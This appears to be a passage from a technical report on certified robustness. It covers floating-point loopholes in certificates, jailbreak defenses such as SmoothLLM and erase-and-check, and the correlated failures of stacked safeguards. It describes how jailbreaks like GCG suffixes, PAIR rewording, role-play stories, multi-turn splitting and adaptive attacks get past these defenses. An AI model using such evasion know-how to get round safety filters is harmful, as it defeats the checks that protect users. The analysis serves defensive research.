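The proof relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of nearby inputs. In a computer, the last digits of a noisy copy can reveal which number the noise was added to, and this classifier used them to tell the copies apart. Nearly all the votes around 0.82 agreed, so taking more copies would only have raised the certified radius and made the error worse.

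Voráček and Hein extended the idea to CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, which they sorted into two groups. Their classifier labeled 1,000 test images correctly with a certified radius of 3, although changing each image by a distance of at most 1 could flip its label. They warn that a company could use such a classifier to cheat on a known test set, as car makers did on diesel emissions tests.

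The repair rounds the noisy images to a fixed grid and draws the rounded values directly, so the only remaining assumption is a supply of fair coin tosses. In the one-number example, the certified radius drops to a correct 0.6. Weakening an assumption usually makes a certificate looser or slower to compute, but for ordinary image classifiers the share of images certified at each radius hardly changed. The time per CIFAR-10 image rose only from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds when the same noise was reused for every image.

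### Certifying the network that actually runs

Rounding affects the classifier's own calculations as well as the calculation of the radius. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied a formally verified certification program that calculates with exact fractions. Its certificates still applied to an ideal network with exact arithmetic, while the real networks used 32-bit numbers.

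For three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the radii researchers normally use, a search found no image that refuted a test image's certificate. Murray then altered the networks by adding large constants, which would cancel out in exact arithmetic but caused large rounding errors in practice. The altered network for handwritten digits still labeled 98.3% of test images correctly, and the program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images, at least 24 of them falsely. For CIFAR-10, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of those issued.

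Murray's own method calculates how far rounding could move the network's output for any image within the radius, and certifies the image only if that error could not change the predicted label. It rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. The table gives the share of test images that the method both certified and labeled correctly. The results in the last column use a tighter bound on rounding errors, based on measurements of the network at higher precision.

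| Images | Assuming exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| Handwritten characters (EMNIST-Balanced) | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

With 64-bit numbers, allowing for rounding did not reduce the number of images the method certified. With 16-bit numbers, the method certified no images at all. This is discouraging for language models, which commonly run at 16 bits or fewer. Murray also lists several well-known verification programs that still assume exact arithmetic, including α,β-CROWN and Marabou.

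Certificates can also fail because different machines may add the same numbers in different orders, which can change the rounded result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic with rounding down, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that interval methods can correctly bound a network's output in exact arithmetic but fail to bound the output of the network in use. They built networks that behave differently depending on the order or precision of the arithmetic, and every verification program they tested gave wrong results on them. Murray's method follows the standard rounding rules and leaves specialized chips and combined operations to future work.

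The most serious failures all involved classifiers built to exploit rounding, so rounding is probably not a serious problem at the usual radii for a developer certifying its own normally trained model. A regulator can't rely on this evidence when the model comes from a company with a reason to cheat, because the company could have built the model to exploit rounding.

### Certified images with the wrong label

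A certificate can be true but cover the wrong changes to an image, and better arithmetic doesn't fix that. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) made smooth changes in shading that were large in Euclidean distance but hard to see. The classifiers mislabeled the altered images and certified the wrong labels. One mislabeled image had a certified radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original.

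On CIFAR-10, the mislabeled images had a larger average radius than natural ones at all four noise levels. With σ = 0.5, the averages were 0.65 for mislabeled images and 0.47 for natural ones. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the mislabeled images had a larger average radius only at the lowest noise level (0.31 compared with 0.30). At the highest level, they averaged 0.64 and the natural ones 1.04. A large radius is therefore not evidence that the label is right, though a small one might be a weak warning sign in some settings.

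Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge that these certificates are "technically correct". The attacks moved the images farther than the certified radius, so they didn't contradict the certificates. But Euclidean distance doesn't match how different two images look to people. A typical ImageNet photograph, at 224 by 224 pixels with three colors, has 150,528 values. Brightening every value by one step out of 255 moves the photograph a distance of √150,528/255, or 1.52. The radius of 1.16 from the earlier example excludes this invisible change but includes turning one color of one pixel fully on.

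Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, show how to convert between measures of distance. If an image has d values, a Euclidean radius of R covers every change that alters no value by more than R/√d. For the photograph, that limit is 0.003, less than one of the 255 steps in a value's range. They add that such distances also measure rotations and other geometric changes poorly. Like a conclusion about missing data, a classifier can look robust on one scale and fragile on another, but an attacker can choose the scale on which the classifier is fragile.

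A certificate guarantees that no image within a certain distance gets a different label, whether or not the current label is right. A classifier that gives every image the same label would therefore get a certificate for every image. An altered image can also get one if the classifier gives the images around it the same wrong label.

Publishing the radii may even help attackers, because they can skip any change smaller than the radius. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an attack that uses this information. It found the smallest change that fools the classifier 74% more often than comparable attacks did, and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%. The paper recommends keeping certificates confidential, which would make it harder for outsiders to check a safety claim.

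### What defenders of certificates promise

Defenders can fairly reply that robustness certificates were never meant to guarantee a correct label. The definition that Mangal and colleagues use requires only that the classifier's answer stay the same within the radius, whether or not that answer is correct. If an attacker changes an image by less than its certified radius, the classifier gives it the same label as the original, so the attack has no effect, even when that label is wrong.

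Some definitions of certified robustness, such as Voráček and Hein's, also require the classifier's label to be correct. A developer can check this on a test set, where people have supplied the labels, but not on a new image from a user.

Mangal and colleagues use the narrower certificate to bound accuracy by counting the test images that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies. The share of such images is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the radius, including ones not yet invented. One of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers labeled 67% of unaltered images correctly, and 49% were both labeled correctly and certified at a radius of 0.5. At a radius of 3, the best classifier's share was only 12%.

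This lower bound depends on the assumptions that changes within the radius never alter an image's correct label and that the test images resemble the images the classifier will be used on. The 49% comes from 500 images, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 53%.

Mangal and colleagues defend simple distances because nobody can write down a formal definition of visual similarity. A second neural network could judge similarity instead, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. They also argue that a classifier used for security must at least resist small changes, and that methods for simple distances help researchers handle rotations and other changes.

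Cullen and colleagues accept that an incomplete defense can still improve security, but they object that names like "certified defense" encourage people to expect more than the proof provides and perhaps to neglect other safeguards. They support this objection mainly by argument, and they call for studies of how users understand such claims. The two sides agree on what the mathematics proves, so the dispute is mostly about whether the proof is useful and how researchers should describe it.

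### How to read a certificate

A reader can first suppose the certificate is true and ask whether the harm could still happen. If it could, a better proof won't help, and the developer has to certify something else. If it couldn't, the next step is to check the certificate's assumptions, including whether the proof covers the system people will actually use. When an assumption is false, the developer can often weaken it and recalculate, as with interval arithmetic, and accept a smaller radius.

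Suppose a company proves that its content filter gives the same verdict on a prompt after any change of up to five characters. This alone doesn't show that the filter stops anything. The company could also report that the filter flagged 80% of a random sample of harmful prompts, and that 50% of the sample was both flagged and certified. Then, apart from sampling error, at least 50% of such prompts would stay flagged after an attacker changed any five characters or fewer.

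The 50% figure doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the whole prompt. The same limit matters for SmoothLLM, a defense that adapts smoothing to prompts by randomly changing their characters.

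## Certificates against jailbreak prompts

*SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapts randomized smoothing to language models. The method runs a model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the responses. It mainly targets attacks that append a suffix to a harmful request. The best known of these, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches for a string of characters, usually gibberish, that makes the model comply. GCG succeeded on 98% of harmful requests to Vicuna and 51% of those to Llama 2, two open models from 2023. But some kinds of random change to a tenth of the suffix's characters cut the success rate to below 1%.

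Since a prompt may or may not contain a suffix, SmoothLLM makes several copies of it and alters characters throughout each one. The model answers each copy, and a judge labels each response harmful or harmless. SmoothLLM returns a harmful response if more than half are labeled harmful, and a harmless one otherwise. With ten copies, an attack therefore has to succeed on at least six.

The model must run once for each copy of a prompt, and the typos make ordinary answers worse. With 5% of characters altered and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Altering more characters can also lead the judge to misclassify replies. Some models replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and Robey and colleagues note that several common judges count that reply as a successful jailbreak.

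### Attacks that fail after k changes

SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that an attack suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack always works if fewer than k of the suffix's characters change and always fails if k or more do. Whether the attack is stopped then depends only on how many of the altered characters happen to fall in the suffix, so the chance of stopping it can be calculated by counting. Robey and colleagues describe k-instability as a simplifying assumption.

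Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested it on Llama 2 and Vicuna. They took 500 harmful requests, generated attacks with GCG and with PAIR (in which a second language model keeps rewording a request until the target complies), and changed more and more characters. The success rate fell roughly exponentially and then leveled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2, with characters replaced one at a time, they fitted the curve

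success rate after i changes = 29.2% × e^(−0.376i) + 1.3%.

PAIR's success rate fell more slowly and leveled off higher, probably because a few typos rarely change what a request means.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra call k-instability "overly conservative", but that describes only one of its two assumptions. Assuming that an attack always works after fewer than k changes makes the certificate too low. Assuming that it always fails after k changes makes the certificate too high, and their experiments contradict this assumption.

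Their replacement allows some attacks to survive. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if, once at least k of its characters have changed, the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε. (This ε is unrelated to the earlier ones.) Suppose a prompt has m characters, of which s are in the suffix, and the defense alters M characters at random. The chance that a single copy is safe, a, is then at least

(1 − ε) × Σ C(s, i) C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M),

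where i runs from k to M, or to s if the suffix is shorter than M. Each term in the sum is the chance that exactly i of the altered characters are in the suffix. For N copies, the chance that at least half are safe is

Σ C(N, t) a^t (1 − a)^(N − t),

where t runs from N/2, rounded up, to N. Setting ε to zero gives the original certificate, apart from a small correction for random replacements that happen to match the character they replace.

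In the case study, an organization wants to stop at least 95% of GCG attacks on Llama 2, so ε is 5%. The curve drops below 5% at six changes, so k is 6. The prompt has 240 characters, including a 100-character suffix, and the defense alters 24 characters in each of ten copies. On average, ten of the 24 fall in the suffix, and the chance that at least six do is 0.978. Each copy is therefore safe with probability at least 0.978(1 − ε), or 92.9%.

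With ten copies, the certified success rate is about 99.998%, or one failure in about 48,000 attacks. Under the original assumption, it would be one failure in about 44 million. Both success rates are far above the target, and the 95% claim holds until ε reaches about 0.29, its breakdown point.

The type of alteration also matters. When Kumarappan and Mehrotra replaced a block of consecutive characters instead of scattered ones, the fitted curve for Llama 2 leveled off at 4.3%. By that curve, reaching 5% would take 28 changes to the suffix, but the defense in the case study makes only 24 in the whole prompt.

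### When ε is only an average

The formula treats ε as an upper bound for every attack, but the curve gives an average over many attacks. An average of 5% could mean that every suffix survives alteration 5% of the time, or that most suffixes never survive and a few usually do. SmoothLLM stops nearly all attacks in the first case, but in the second those few suffixes regularly get past it.

To find the worst mix, suppose some attacks never survive six or more changes and the rest survive with probability v. If the average is 5%, the second group makes up at most 5%/v of all attacks. An attack in this group succeeds on a single copy with probability 1 − 0.978(1 − v), and the binomial formula gives its chance of succeeding on at least six of ten copies. Multiplying that chance by the group's share gives the overall attack success rate against the defense.

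| Survival rate v | Share of attacks | Chance that each beats the defense | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 0.002% | 0.002% |
| 25% | 20% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 40% | 4.0% |
| 73.5% | 6.8% | 91% | 6.2% |
| 100% | 5% | 100% | 5.0% |

The worst value of v is about 73.5%, where the defense stops about 93.8% of attacks, below the 95% target. No other mix with the same average does worse, because the chance of beating the defense, divided by v, is highest at 73.5%, and attacks that never survive add almost nothing to the total. If ε is only an average, the 95% claim fails at about 4% instead of 29%.

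Running more copies makes this worst case worse, because a majority vote amplifies whichever outcome is more likely. If an attack has a 60% chance of succeeding on each copy, it becomes more likely to win the majority vote as the number of copies grows.

| Copies | Certified success if no attack survives more than 5% of the time | Certified success if the average is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.5% | 94.95% |
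| 10 | 99.998% | 93.8% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 89.8% |

The 5% tolerance is also rounded up. On the fitted curve, the average success rate is 4.4% after exactly six changes and about 2.2% over all copies with six or more. With an average of 2.2%, the defense still stops about 97% of attacks under the worst mix, which meets the target.

However, extending the curve back to zero changes gives a success rate of only about 30%, so most of the suffixes in the average apparently didn't work even before they were altered. If those suffixes also fail after alteration, the ones that did work still succeed about 7% of the time (2.2% divided by 30.5%), and the defense might stop only 91% of the working suffixes. This figure is more relevant because the definition of k-instability covers only suffixes that work.

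A developer could avoid much of this uncertainty by measuring each attack separately. Suppose 500 randomly chosen attacks each go through many alterations, and none survives more than 5% of the time. The formula for clean tests then gives a bound, with 95% confidence, of at most 0.6% of attacks of that kind surviving more than 5% of the time. Even if all of those beat the defense, it would stop at least 99.4% of attacks. This takes many more runs than fitting a curve to the pooled results, but needs no assumption about how survival varies between attacks.

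An attacker who keeps reusing one of the 6.8% in the worst mix would succeed on about 91% of attempts, whatever the average.

### Attackers who know the defense

Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that attackers can't see the random alterations and don't adapt their suffixes to them. Their ε comes from attacks on an undefended model, where a suffix can succeed without surviving any alterations. An attacker who knows about SmoothLLM can look for suffixes that still work after being altered, and ε for those could be much higher. The formula would still be correct, but a developer who used the lower ε would overestimate how well SmoothLLM protects the model.

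Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM against an adaptive attack. GCG needs gradients, which SmoothLLM's character changes don't provide, so they attacked a similar defense that does provide them and tried the resulting suffixes on SmoothLLM. These suffixes were no stronger than ordinary GCG suffixes. This is some evidence for the defense, but the test covers only one way of adapting, and a better substitute defense might have produced stronger suffixes.

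PAIR needs no gradients, so it can attack SmoothLLM directly. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares PAIR prompts written for an undefended model with prompts written against the defended one.

| Model with SmoothLLM | PAIR success, not adapted | PAIR success, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 52% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 40% |
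| Qwen2.5 | 24% | 28% |
| Llama 2 | 6% | 8% |

Adapting helped on all four models, but the increases are small and may be partly due to chance. The first column matters more for the certificate. Without adapting, PAIR beat SmoothLLM on about half of the requests to Vicuna, because PAIR rewrites the whole request and has no fragile suffix for SmoothLLM to disrupt.

Such defenses have a poor record overall. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). It adds that researchers no longer test most defenses against strong adaptive attacks, and often reuse a fixed set of prompts that once worked on older models. People also regularly invent jailbreaks that automated searches miss, so a thorough test needs human attackers. An ε measured on old attacks is therefore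 closer to a lower bound than an upper bound on what a determined attacker can achieve.

Lin, Niu and colleagues prove a certificate that says nothing about suffixes. If the model refuses each altered copy with probability at least

1/2 + √(ln(1/η)/(2N)),

then the majority vote stops the attack with probability at least 1 − η. For ten copies and a 95% target, this requires a refusal rate of 88.7% per copy. They call the bound tight, but the exact binomial calculation requires only about 70%. The larger difficulty is finding out the refusal rate for prompts that attackers haven't written yet. This certificate applies to more kinds of attack than SmoothLLM's, but the developer has to assume most of what the certificate is supposed to establish.

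### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a defense called erase-and-check, whose certificate doesn't depend on attacks being fragile. A safety filter checks the full prompt and every version with 1 to d tokens erased from the end. If the filter flags any of them, the defense rejects the prompt.

To prove this, suppose an attacker appends at most d tokens to a harmful request that the filter would flag. One of the erased versions is then the original request, so the filter flags it. This holds however the attacker chose the suffix, so the certificate also covers attackers who adapt, as long as they only append tokens, and no more than d.

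The defense is therefore certain to catch at least the share of harmful requests that the filter detects when they are plain, which a developer can measure without running any attacks. With Llama 2 as the filter, the detection rate was 92% on 520 plain requests. A small classifier based on the DistilBERT model and trained for the purpose caught all 120 requests in its test set. By the formula for clean tests, this result supports a detection rate of at least 97.5%. The classifier had trained on 400 other requests from the same collection, so its detection rate on users' harmful requests could be lower.

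Kumar and colleagues also compare their rule with a majority vote over the same erased versions. A majority vote can certify suffixes of at most d/2 tokens, because a longer one could make most versions look harmless. Their rule avoids this limit by rejecting the prompt after a single flag. It does not guarantee that harmless prompts will get through, but attackers have little reason to make a harmless prompt look harmful.

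This method can cause false refusals, because a harmless prompt has to pass every check and cutting it short can change its meaning. For example, "Explain how to make a bomb shelter" becomes a request for a bomb when its last word is removed. Increasing d weakens the assumption about the attacker without lowering the certified detection rate, but it gives the filter more chances to reject a harmless prompt.

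In Kumar and colleagues' tests with d = 20, 97% of harmless prompts passed with Llama 2 as the filter and 98% with the trained classifier. But these were easy prompts written by ChatGPT, averaging about 14 tokens, such as questions about how solar energy works. Lin, Niu and colleagues measured a much larger loss on a test of following detailed instructions, where Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 61.6% to 34.4% with erase-and-check and to 31.3% with SmoothLLM. Erase-and-check gave much better protection for a similar loss of usefulness, letting through 12% of adaptive PAIR attacks on Vicuna, compared with 60% for SmoothLLM. The 12% is only a test result, because erase-and-check's certificate doesn't cover PAIR either.

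A developer can relax the assumption about where the attacker adds tokens, but the number of checks then grows quickly. For a prompt of 40 tokens and d = 20, there are 21 versions to check if the added tokens must come at the end, about 600 if they can form one block anywhere, and about 620 billion if they can be scattered throughout the prompt. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments with scattered tokens, the trained classifier took 0.3 seconds per prompt to cover two added tokens and 28 seconds to cover six.

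### A certificate with a faulty proof

Erase-and-check doesn't cover an attacker who changes words in the original request. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a certificate that does, up to a limit on how many tokens the attacker can replace. The defense shows the model many random subsets of the prompt's tokens and takes a majority vote on whether to refuse. If few subsets contain a replaced token, the attacker can't change enough votes to reverse the majority.

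The paper recommends keeping 70% of the tokens in each subset, and reports that this certifies an average of more than 14 replaced tokens. That figure can't be right, because a single replaced token appears in 70% of the subsets and in the worst case changes the vote in all of them, which is enough to reverse the majority. The theorem requires the winning answer to lead by more than 1 − 2ρ of the votes, where ρ is the share of subsets that contain no replaced token, but its proof arrives at 2(1 − ρ). For one replaced token, ρ is 30%, so the lead would have to be more than 140% of the votes, which is impossible.

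Under the condition in the proof, the recommended setting certifies nothing. Keeping only 30% of the tokens would certify at most one replaced token, while the published median is 21. The defense may still work well in practice, since Cheng and colleagues report that it cut GCG's success rate on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. But that result applies only to particular attacks, and a developer who relied on the published radius would have a guarantee that doesn't follow from its assumptions.

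### Jailbreaks in ordinary language

Many jailbreaks spread the harmful intent through the whole prompt instead of adding gibberish or a detachable suffix. For example, they might wrap a request in a story or ask the model to play a character who has no rules. Changing a tenth of the characters leaves the story intelligible, and erasing the end may never uncover a plain harmful request for the filter to catch.

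Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested both defenses on six open models with 100 jailbreaks of this kind, mostly collected from public sources. They didn't adapt the prompts to the defenses. The average success rate was 13.3% with no defense, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 13.2% with erase-and-check. Erase-and-check had the same rate whether it erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. Attacks like these don't contradict either theorem, so Pratap and colleagues call a certificate "silent" when its assumption fails.

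The averages do not show the large differences between models. Four of the six refused all 100 prompts without any defense, so a defense could help only the other two, Phi-4 and Granite 4.1.

| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 43% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 11% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 0% | 1% |
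| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pratap and colleagues suggest that typos made Phi-4 less likely to recognize requests it had learned to refuse. This is plausible, but the increase has a p-value of about 0.03 and was the largest in 30 comparisons, so it may be partly chance. The increases under erase-and-check are probably due to random variation between runs, labeling errors or the way the audit applied the defense, because a filter that only rejects prompts can't make a model answer more of them. If so, changes of a few points elsewhere in the table may not mean much either.

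Both certificates also cover only one prompt at a time, but an attacker can spread a request over several messages that each look harmless. Pratap and colleagues tested this with four-message conversations and a different defense, which monitors the whole conversation. The four models that had refused every request made in a single prompt complied between 5% and 76% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest compliance rate of all six models.

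## Combining several safeguards without assuming independence

No single safeguard covers every attack, so developers usually stack several. A request for nerve-agent instructions might have to get past an input filter, the model's own refusal training and an output filter. People making safety arguments often multiply the layers' miss rates, the share of harmful cases each layer fails to stop. If three layers miss 5%, 10% and 8%, multiplying gives 0.04%, or one harmful case in 2,500. This is correct if the misses are independent, meaning that each layer is no more likely to miss a harmful case that got past the previous layer than any other harmful case.

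Even without assuming independence, the individual miss rates limit the joint miss rate. Any case that gets past all three layers gets past the first, which misses 5%, so the joint miss rate is at most 5%. In general, it can't exceed the smallest individual miss rate, a limit known as a Fréchet bound. The individual rates alone can't give a tighter limit, because the following mix of 1,000 harmful cases reaches this one.

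| Cases | Layer A (misses 5%) | Layer B (misses 10%) | Layer C (misses 8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | misses | misses | misses |
| 30 | catches | misses | misses |
| 20 | catches | misses | catches |
| 900 | catches | catches | catches |

The lower bound is zero because the layers' 230 misses could all be different cases. The identified set is therefore 0% to 5%, and testing the layers one at a time can't narrow it. A fourth layer lowers the upper bound only if it misses less than 5% of cases on its own.

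Layers can miss the same cases without sharing any flaw. Suppose a tenth of harmful cases are hard and the layers catch all the others. Of the hard cases, layer A misses 50%, B misses all and C misses 80%, independently of one another. Their overall miss rates are then 5%, 10% and 8%. Multiplying these rates gives 0.04%, but 4% of harmful cases get past all three layers, a hundred times as many. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee made this argument in the 1980s about separately written programs.

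### What partial knowledge adds

A cap on how often two layers miss together also caps the joint miss rate of the whole stack. If layers A and C both miss at most 1% of cases, all three miss at most 1%. For two layers with miss rates a and c, and a correlation r between their misses, the share that both miss is exactly

ac + r√(a(1 − a)c(1 − c)).

For A and C, this is 0.4% if r is 0, 1.0% if r is 0.1, and 2.2% if r is 0.3. Even if every pair of layers were independent, all three could miss up to 0.4% of cases, ten times the product, because independence within each pair doesn't imply independence among all three.

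A developer might instead suspect one common cause, such as an encoding that none of the layers can read. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed safety architecture, gives a bound for this situation. It assumes that the common cause affects at most a share γ of harmful cases (this γ is unrelated to the earlier Γ). It also assumes that the layers miss independently in all other cases, with miss rates there of at most ε₁, ε₂ and so on. In the worst case, every layer fails when the common cause is present, so the joint miss rate is at most

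γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂ × …

| Common-cause share γ | Ceiling with three layers | Ceiling with six (two at each rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 0.000016% |
| 0.1% | 0.14% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 1.04% | 1.00% |

The ceiling never falls below γ, however many layers the developer adds. The true rate could be lower, because some layers may still work when the common cause is present. The claim that the three layers jointly miss at most 0.1% has a breakdown point of γ = 0.06%, or about one harmful case in 1,700. Ordinary tests of each layer provide little evidence that γ is that small. A test set with no examples of the unreadable encoding may give correct miss rates for all other cases but provides no information about γ.

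### When every layer has to work

In some systems, a single failure can cause harm. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a care-home robot that plans with a language model. One layer checks the plan against the caregiver's instructions and the home's rules. A second checks that the robot is certified to act in its current surroundings, and a third controls its movements. The layers' illustrative success rates are 95%, 90% and 92%, so their failure rates are again 5%, 10% and 8%.

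The three failure rates are 5%, 10% and 8%. The chance of at least one failure can't exceed their sum, 23%, so the robot is safe at least 77% of the time, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, the figure is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92, or 78.7%.

| How the layers' failures overlap | One working layer is enough | Every layer must work |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 23% |
| As independence predicts | 0.04% | 21.3% |
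| As much as possible | 5% | 10% |

Layers that use the same language model will probably tend to fail together. If they do, assuming independence underestimates the system's failure rate when one working layer is enough, and overestimates it when every layer must work. These errors are reversed if the layers tend to fail in different cases. Assuming independence can understate the failure rate by a factor of 125 when one working layer is enough, but it is never wrong by much more than a factor of two when every layer must work.

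Bensalem and colleagues also suppose that each pair of layers fails together in 2% of runs. They add the three overlaps to 77% and call the result, 83%, a lower bound on safety, but it is an upper bound. If all three layers fail in a run, the calculation subtracts that run three times, once with each failure rate, and adds it back three times, once with each overlap, so it counts the run as safe. Their own exact figure, which assumes that all three layers fail together in 0.4% of runs, is 82.6%, already below their lower bound. With these failure rates and overlaps, safety can be anywhere from 81% to 83%, so the correct lower bound is 81%.

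In another calculation, Bensalem and colleagues avoid assuming independence by multiplying conditional success rates. The first layer succeeds in 95% of runs, the second in 94% of the runs where the first did, and the third in 96% of the runs where both did, so all three succeed in 85.7% of runs. This method is exact if the rates are right. However, these rates imply that the first two layers fail together in 4.3% of runs, so the 85.7% and the 82.6% can't describe the same robot.

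### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Studies of exam questions, forecasts, programs and safety checks all find that language models' errors overlap much more than they would if they were independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more, and so did more accurate models, as with the judges of harm discussed earlier. Some of this agreement may arise because one wrong answer is more plausible than the others.

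Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. For human forecasters, the correlations are typically 0.1 to 0.3, but those figures come from other research, so the comparison is rough.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported that 27 versions of a missile-defense program, each written by a different programmer, failed together far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Of a million random tests, 429 made at least two programs fail, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. One common mistake, made by different agents in different programming languages, was to calculate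 the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

Taking the majority answer of three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one program with 10,469 failures accounted for more than half of the original average, and the other two programs in a group could usually outvote it. At the 95th percentile, voting reduced failures only from 429 to 419.

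Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. On an average problem, 66% of pairs of programs shared significantly more failures than chance would predict. A majority vote of five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of that gain. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

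*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence for safeguards. It tested five checks on 560 AI-agent actions that they should have blocked. Four were language-model judges, and the fifth was a set of 174 rules that search the action's text for dangerous patterns.

| Pair of layers | Each misses | Product | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
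| Rules and one model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The second judge missed about half of the actions that the first had missed, while the rules missed 12% of them. Judges from different companies missed the same actions about as often as judges from the same company did. Adding a different kind of mechanism therefore seems to help more than adding another company's model.

This doesn't justify multiplying the miss rates of rules and judges. Yang's planned statistical test failed to establish their independence, mostly because there were too few joint misses for a precise estimate. On risky commands collected by another team, the overlap between rules and judges was about midway between the level expected under independence and the maximum possible. Nobody in the experiment was trying to evade the checks, but an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none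 of them.

Yang also tried to estimate how much of the judges' overlap came from some actions being hard for every judge. The estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method. The cause of the overlap affects which remedy will work, though it doesn't change the joint miss rate. Replacing one judge may help if two judges share a flaw, but probably won't if the action is hard for any model to recognize as harmful.

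### Testing safeguards together

A developer can avoid assuming independence by running every layer on the same harmful cases and counting those that all of them miss. In normal use, the first layer to block an action ends the process, so the test has to continue after a block and record every layer's result. The Clopper-Pearson bound then applies to the joint misses, however the layers depend on one another. Yang's rules and judge jointly missed 7 of 560 actions, which gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the joint miss rate if those actions are an independent random sample of the actions the claim covers.

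To support a joint miss rate of 0.04%, a developer would need to test about 7,500 harmful cases and find no joint miss. Multiplying the layers' individual miss rates is tempting because a few hundred cases are enough for rough estimates of those rates (5%, 10% and 8%). The developer can save money by running the expensive layers only on cases that the cheaper ones missed, but must still start with about 7,500 cases.

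Joint tests also show how much a layer adds to the stack. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule layer missed 20% fewer harmful actions. But any three of the judges would already have caught all the harmful actions that the new rules caught, so the stack was no safer. The measured miss rate can also depend on whether referring an action to a human counts as stopping it. One judge missed 1.4% of the actions if it did and 9.8% if it didn't. The lower figure is appropriate only if a human will review those referrals.

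A guarantee against attackers requires attacking the whole stack of safeguards. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) distinguish three things a test can measure. Attacking each safeguard separately shows whether the same harmful requests succeed against all of them. Running all the safeguards on the same prompts shows whether they fail on the same inputs. Attacking the assembled stack shows what a real attacker could achieve, which neither of the other tests bounds.

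The experiment tested six safeguards around Vicuna with 100 harmful requests and three rounds of attacks. The first row of the table gives the product of the safeguards' separate results.

| Method | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Multiplying the six separate success rates | 14% |
| Counting requests that succeeded against all six separately | 47% |
| Attacking the assembled stack | 57% |
| Attacking the strongest of the six alone | 65% |

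Multiplying the six rates gives an estimate that is far too low, partly because they all include the same model's refusals. About a quarter of the attacks failed with no safeguard, and the product counts those failures six times. The second method's estimate is also too low, probably partly because the attacks involve chance. An attacker who could beat all six safeguards may still fail against one of them in a particular round.

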